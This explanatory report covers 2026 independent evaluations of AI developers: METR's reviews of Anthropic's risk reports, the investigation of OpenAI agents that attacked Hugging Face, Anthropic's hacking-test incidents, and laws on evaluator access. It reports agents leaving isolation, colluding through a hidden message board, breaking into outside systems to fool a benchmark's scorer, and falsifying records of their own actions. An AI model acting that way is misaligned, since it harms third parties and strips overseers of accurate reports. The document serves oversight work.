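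METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. Anthropic makes the argument and selects the evidence, and METR judges whether the evidence is good enough, whereas in the pilot METR chose the question and gathered evidence on it.

METR can usually see more than the public can. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for the first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare them. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, also drew on an unredacted version of the report.

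In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR also criticised its framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

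The small sample alone was a serious weakness. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answered "no" to a question, up to 14% of all staff could still answer "yes", at the 95% confidence level.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also gave METR non-public material for this review, and METR used some that the company had shared for an earlier one.

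Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR updated its review to match and published both versions. It recommended the original review to readers. If METR had published only the updated one, readers might not have learned how weak the first argument was.

### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covered its models as of 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the public version moderately encouraging, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR had access to the private version, so it could partly check whether the public one left out the worst.

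METR began with a brief review of the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, so they could see what Anthropic had removed from the public version but not what it had left out of both. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions.

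To review the section on automated R&D, METR had extensive internal data as well as the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two versions of the report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. The public version described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures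 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but it would also have been consistent with an estimate of 1.2. Only someone with the private version could see how much the wording concealed. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

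### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR obtained the internal data during a longer assessment of Anthropic that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

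METR took no payment for this work either, and it reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic therefore has little financial influence over METR, but METR depends on the company for access.

That access was broad, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received permission to run the unreleased models. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for those models, although it had tested internal models itself in the pilot. Interviews partly make up for these limits, because evaluators who can question researchers may learn about data they would not have known to request.

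Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

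The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of models or the method of analysis. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities and so made the later growth look faster than it was.

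METR also used evidence that it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

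These redactions were a bigger problem than they would have been for a clear-cut finding, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own staff disagreed about the result. Readers who might have sided with the minority could not weigh the evidence themselves. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

It is also unclear what result Anthropic would have wanted. The company was preparing to go public, and investors might welcome rapid progress. Amodei was also citing AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason for the industry to slow down. The finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is therefore weak evidence of METR's independence. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence, because METR publicly said that Anthropic had understated the facts.

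Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, which is a serious reason if the risk under study is AI progress itself. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues instead that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, before the assessment came out.

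Cotra also wants competitors to copy safety methods, such as monitoring, from published details, because companies rarely share those details privately. McCandlish, however, was talking about ways to speed up research. The two positions conflict only when the same document reveals both kinds of information, but an assessment of how fast a company is improving its models will often reveal both.

### Changed terms and METR's proposal

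The table compares three of the 2026 exercises.

| Exercise | What METR saw | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information | Leave silently and redact or anonymise non-public facts, but not veto the report | METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
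| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal version of Anthropic's report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Decline requests and redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but didn't use it. Readers lost the most evidence in the assessment where METR had the deepest access to internal data. Giving an evaluator more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence, because the additional material is often what a company most wants to keep secret.

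The clearest improvement was METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic also made silent withdrawal harder by announcing METR's presence and promising that METR would publish its results, but it did so nine weeks into an eleven-week assessment.

METR has since proposed a standard set of questions, in three parts, that it would answer publicly with developers' help. The alignment questions cover what a company's internal incidents show and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The control questions cover whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. The questions on AI R&D acceleration, the subject of the Anthropic assessment, cover how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

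The proposal's part on alignment addresses the weakness in METR's reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol, because an evaluator who sees training records as well as incident logs is more likely to notice that a model has learned to hide misbehaviour. METR would still need each developer's agreement to see these records and logs.

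## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI agreed on terms with three outside investigators.

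Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August. An appendix lists what data the investigators had at each stage, so readers can follow how the evidence affected the findings.

### What OpenAI allowed

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but had about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

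The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was reasonable because the benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the agreement left out the equivalent question about training. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. The investigators could not pursue this, so their report explains how the test encouraged the behaviour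 but does not establish whether OpenAI's training did too.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the agents' transcripts support the end date. Checking the start date was outside the investigation's scope. In a talk at the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI had said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, both of which fell outside the period under investigation.

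Nearly all the evidence came from an even shorter period, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the affected system, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then. OpenAI assured them that they weren't missing any critical steps.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Although the precaution is understandable, it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not test what they would have done in slightly different circumstances.

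OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and some of the others appear as paraphrases. The report includes METR's usual redaction statement, but that doesn't cover the changes the investigators made to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

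### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigation was originally going to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, each time after they submitted a draft describing gaps in the data.

| Visit | Agents' transcripts | Message board | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | A partial copy of 150,000 entries; all 1.2 million arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
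| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million entries | How agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | How the agents' large joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. The investigators identified about 63,000 separate messages and about 6,000 files, of which they could decode about 4,500.

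After the first visit, the investigators mainly objected that they didn't know how OpenAI had built the datasets or what was missing from them. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps to readers. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying it would need substantially more time to reconstruct everything they had asked for.

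On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. It then searched for the agents behind about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of the messages. Allowing for failed searches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of messages about the attack, so the investigators had not seen the transcripts behind most of them.

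OpenAI had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, the message board's address, or the vulnerabilities the agents used. A later search for the message board's address alone found 1,196 transcripts from 7 to 13 July, so the first set can't have included every transcript that matched. Perhaps OpenAI had required several signs at once, or had stopped at a manageable number.

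As with the invented keyword search earlier, more transcripts chosen the same way would not have revealed the problem. The investigators found it because they could also sample from a second dataset, the message board.

The investigators sent OpenAI another proposal on 13 August, and the next day OpenAI agreed to supply most of what they wanted. The 1,196 transcripts were selected using a rule that was simple enough for an outsider to understand and similar to one the investigators had suggested. Of these, 1,074 were from the research model and 122 were from GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. About 180 were also in the earlier set.

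The new transcripts corrected some basic misunderstandings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, usually that of one that sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. The investigators also became confident that a name on the board usually referred to the same agent throughout, which they had to know to work out who had organised what.

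The most serious new finding was that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. An earlier scan for deception had missed them. The investigators found them through follow-up work and a new scan, so the extra time may have mattered as much as the extra transcripts.

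The report also revised the first public account of the agents' motives. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's disclosure, had written that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the report's summary suggests. Among 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. An AI analyst judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

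### The check on 100 messages

On the third visit the investigators repeated their completeness check with the larger set of transcripts. They took another 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, again leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the agent but not the action, often because that part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the last message to any agent. (The report's detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which would make 101, but the difference is too small to matter.)

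Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. One failure in 100 random draws supports a slightly weaker claim, that with 95% confidence the share is at least about 95%. They also estimated that their dataset contained a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts were missing pieces. A result of 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true share between 86% and 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' machines had reset, put the loss from resets at 3% to 4%.

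This check could have revealed selective disclosure. If OpenAI had withheld an important agent's transcript, that agent's messages would have remained on the board without a matching transcript. To hide the gap, OpenAI would also have had to remove those messages and other agents' replies to them.

But the check could only find gaps that left a trace on the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have written no messages to sample, and a search for the board's address would have missed its transcript. The sample was also likely to miss agents that wrote few messages. An agent that wrote only one of the 63,000 messages had about a 1 in 630 chance of being included.

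Some agents also communicated through other parts of the same internal system, and others exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the internal system. The investigators had a similar impression but did not examine the figure carefully.

The copy of the board might have been incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and says agents had gained administrator access to the underlying system by the 19th, so the agents could have deleted messages first. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages during the main period, but they had no transcripts from the later break-in.

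The check also could not show that a transcript was accurate. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted any of the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no signs that it had. The agents themselves had produced the falsified records. A sufficiently skilful falsification would have been undetectable, but the investigators would then have expected to see some moderately successful attempts as well.

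### An analyst that had taken part

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially as many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of Sol. Sol searched and classified the records, wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and carried out the completeness check.

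The first of three risks Wijk and colleagues discuss is ordinary error. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice the missing data, and they expect other mistakes remain.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

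Finally, Sol might have deliberately misled the investigators. It had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to protect them. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

These risks matter most for findings that something rarely or never happened. A person can look up a message that the report quotes. But the investigators also found that agents very rarely reasoned about deceiving humans, and that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and none did. Those findings depend on Sol having reported every case it came across. There is direct evidence that it didn't always do so, because the scan that found 96 transcripts with falsified records missed several that the investigators already knew about, including one from the agent that had started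 the board.

The investigators could have reduced the risk by running another developer's model on a sample of the transcripts and comparing the results. OpenAI would have had to share confidential transcripts outside the company or allow an open model to run on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues say an investigation like theirs would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help. That is hard to dispute, but OpenAI also decided how much time they had.

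In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators expects future cases to be harder to investigate and lists several things that made this one easier: the agents reasoned in ordinary language, they weren't generally much more capable than people, and nobody had strong reason to think that the AI analysts would try to sabotage the investigation.

### Criticism of the terms

Forum commenters objected mainly to the conditions of the investigation. One praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. This commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Another suggested that Congress subpoena material that OpenAI had not shown METR.

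The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They pointed out that OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, that its researchers had been forthcoming, and that it had collected new data at their request. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

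The report gives OpenAI's reasons only as the investigators describe them. OpenAI redacted material to protect intellectual property, and it initially declined to supply broader data because of the time needed. The second reason looks weaker in hindsight because OpenAI produced a nearly complete set of transcripts within two weeks, although that set was narrower than the one the investigators had first proposed.

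The critics are right that OpenAI controlled too much, particularly the questions and the dates. They give too little weight to what happened in August, when the investigators showed that the evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI confirmed this and supplied more. But the terms did not require OpenAI to do either.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, informed in part by the investigation. The investigators, METR and Redwood, had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and verifying its claims was outside the scope of their work.

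### METR's list and Anthropic's inquiry

Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published its view of what such an investigation should involve. According to The Decoder, METR said independent researchers should lead the work or at least review it in depth. They should find out what happened and trace the behaviour to its causes in training. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

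In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR to investigate four incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's list.

| What METR asked for | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic inquiry |
|---|---|---|
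| Running the models involved and reproducing the behaviour | Not possible for the main model | Unclear |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for 7–13 July, but only on the third visit | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope | Unclear |
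| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with extension by mutual agreement |

By METR's standard, the outside investigation of OpenAI's incident was a narrow first inquiry. It left out three subjects on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

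Anthropic's terms are better on time and on transcripts. The company can still refuse an extension, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. The scope may also have narrowed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described both Anthropic's own incidents and the one during the UK AI Security Institute's test, then mentioned a planned review by METR. The agreement announced in September covers only Anthropic's own four incidents, and Anthropic said it would assess the institute's transcripts itself.

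Anthropic found more evidence while preparing for the inquiry. It had already found three incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This search was far larger than OpenAI's, but it also relied on a model to judge transcripts from its own family of models.

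Anthropic's analysis also shows what the OpenAI investigators lost because they could not run the research model. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying in their chains of thought that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript, after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

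Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed, and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that interpretation. In the OpenAI incident, the outside investigators based their account of why agents attacked Hugging Face mostly on the agents' chains of thought, and the investigators could not run the same test on the main model.

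## Laws and commitments on access to frontier models

The companies in METR's assessments could have refused to take part. Since 2025, the European Union, California, New York State and the White House have each adopted rules or pledges on outside testing. Some require a developer to report whether outsiders tested its model. Others require it to hire an outside auditor, or specify the access that the auditor must get. A regulator may also have the power to require access for itself.

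A law can require audits without ensuring that auditors get the records they need. Auditors struggled to get those records under New York City's hiring law, for example.

| Instrument | Report on outside testing | Hire an outside evaluator | Give the evaluator particular access | Regulator can test the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | To the regulator, on request | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
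| EU code of practice (voluntary way of complying with the Act) | To the regulator | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, but in general terms | Only through the Act |
| California's SB 53 (law) | To the public | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (law, from January 2027) | To the public | No | No | No |
| White House Accord (pledge) | No | Yes | No | No |

### What the EU code requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, but lets developers do the evaluations themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds commitments for companies that sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to show the European Commission another way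 that they comply with the Act.

The code requires signatories to evaluate a model themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it too. A company may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. It must justify either exception in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

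The exception for safer models depends heavily on the company's own evidence. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, which the company usually runs itself. If its tests fail to bring out the new model's full ability, the company could qualify for the exception and skip the outside evaluation most likely to reveal the mistake.

Under the code, evaluators should also get at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and the model's system prompt, training data and past test results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method. Anthropic had signed the code, but METR had 10 business days each with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. This suggests that the 20-day guideline is not yet normal practice. It doesn't prove a breach, because 20 days is a guideline for most cases and other evaluators may have had longer.

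After releasing a model, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought. Signatories set the criteria for choosing these evaluators but must publish those criteria.

### Three levels of "appropriate" access

The code repeatedly calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that access includes. It defines "appropriate" by three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues matched each standard to a level of access.

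| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries to several versions, including earlier checkpoints and one without training to refuse; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Also word probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's own data, and the filters' responses | Also the settings the model runs with, and how the developer carried out its tests | At least 20 business days |
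| AL3, "more innovative" | Also the model's full internal activity, more flexible retraining, and the filters themselves | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation results. A company can mix levels, for example by providing AL2 model access and AL3 information.

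Charnock and colleagues argue for AL1 as the legal minimum, although the code explicitly requires access to chains of thought and to model versions with few safeguards only for monitoring after release. They reason that giving the same access before release costs about as much and is about as risky, so evaluators should probably get it then too. They also point out that the code requires tests of whether safeguards work, which an evaluator can hardly run without knowing what the safeguards are. AL1 therefore includes quite a lot of information on safeguards, even though it is labelled "minimal information".

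This is a sensible reading, but a company could dispute it because the requirement appears in the code's rules on monitoring and not in its rules on evaluation before release. Charnock and colleagues accept that the code is open to interpretation and that meeting "best practice" may not always be enough to comply.

A deeper problem is that the first two standards depend on what companies already do. AL2 is considered the state of the art partly because OpenAI had let some outsiders retrain its models, and because OpenAI and Anthropic had shared details of their filters with government testers. AL3 goes beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box access on a closed model. One developer that grants more access can therefore raise the standard for its competitors, but if all developers stay cautious, "appropriate" access will stay shallow even if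 evaluators need more.

The paper argues that AL2 is already within developers' reach because existing precautions can handle most of the security risk.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. This power doesn't depend on the code or on what other companies do. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

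The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to support white-box access, though a company might challenge a particular demand. The Commission must give reasons for its request, set a deadline and state the possible fines. It can appoint outside experts of its own choosing to do the work. Before demanding access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

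A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a company that answers a formal request for information with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" material, though the Commission would have to discover that something was missing. None of METR's agreements is known to include a penalty for an incomplete answer. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

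The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92. The article doesn't require the Commission to announce a demand for access or to publish what it finds, so it could carry out a first evaluation without outsiders knowing.

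The power also may not cover a model that only its developer's staff and agents use, like the one Anthropic kept for internal use in July 2026. The Act is mainly about models that developers put on the EU market.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

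A developer can comply with the law by truthfully reporting that no third party was involved, and it does not have to explain why. A developer that did use outside evaluators does not have to say how much time they had or which version they tested. "METR evaluated this model" could describe either a two-day trial of an early checkpoint or a two-month study with full access.

California's law is more useful on redactions. A company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the complete version for five years. In METR's pilot with four companies, readers couldn't tell where details had been removed. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the EU's.

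Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's, it relies on published frameworks and does not require an outside audit. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law also sets up an office for AI developers within the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state's law gives evaluators a right of access if a developer turns them away.

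### The White House Accord

The federal government has avoided compulsory testing. A June 2026 executive order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. But according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order also provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any compulsory system would need. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress could draw on it.

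On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page document:

- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
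- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The Accord is voluntary, although it mentions that Congress or regulators might later turn it into binding rules. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

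The document originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

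An auditor hired on the last permitted day could start a month before the standards exist. Because these are each company's internal standards, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls meet them even if the standards are weak.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, lists other gaps. The Accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and outside review of auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, and would benefit from such rules, but the gaps are real. The published terms also don't specify what an auditor may see, whether the auditor can test a model or only read documents, who sets the scope, or whether anyone outside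 the company will read the report.

O'Brien and Miller reported that some of the voluntary commitments seven companies made to President Biden called for third-party oversight but did not detail who would do the auditing.

Two of the signatories have already shown how much discretion the Accord leaves them. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's "employee-like access". According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it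 considers a redaction justified.

OpenAI said that its much narrower agreements with four assessors also fulfill the Accord, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible. If both arrangements satisfy the Accord, it is a promise to have an auditor, with almost no terms governing what the auditor can find out.

Anthropic's fixed categories are much narrower than the right it had to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. That assessment began in August, so it may have run under older terms.

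### Standards for evaluators and protection for researchers

A law or contract could fill some of these gaps by referring to a professional standard. One candidate is AEF-1, published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its central rule on access, that evaluators need enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, evaluators should get the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities. They should also be able to retrain the model if customers can.

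This rule ties access to the claim being tested, much as Cen and Alur suggested for audits in general. A fixed list would be easier to enforce, but it would soon be out of date and would give some evaluators more access than they need. AEF-1's weakness is that somebody has to decide what is "sufficient". Developers do not have to follow AEF-1, so in a dispute the evaluator can only decline the work or publish a complaint.

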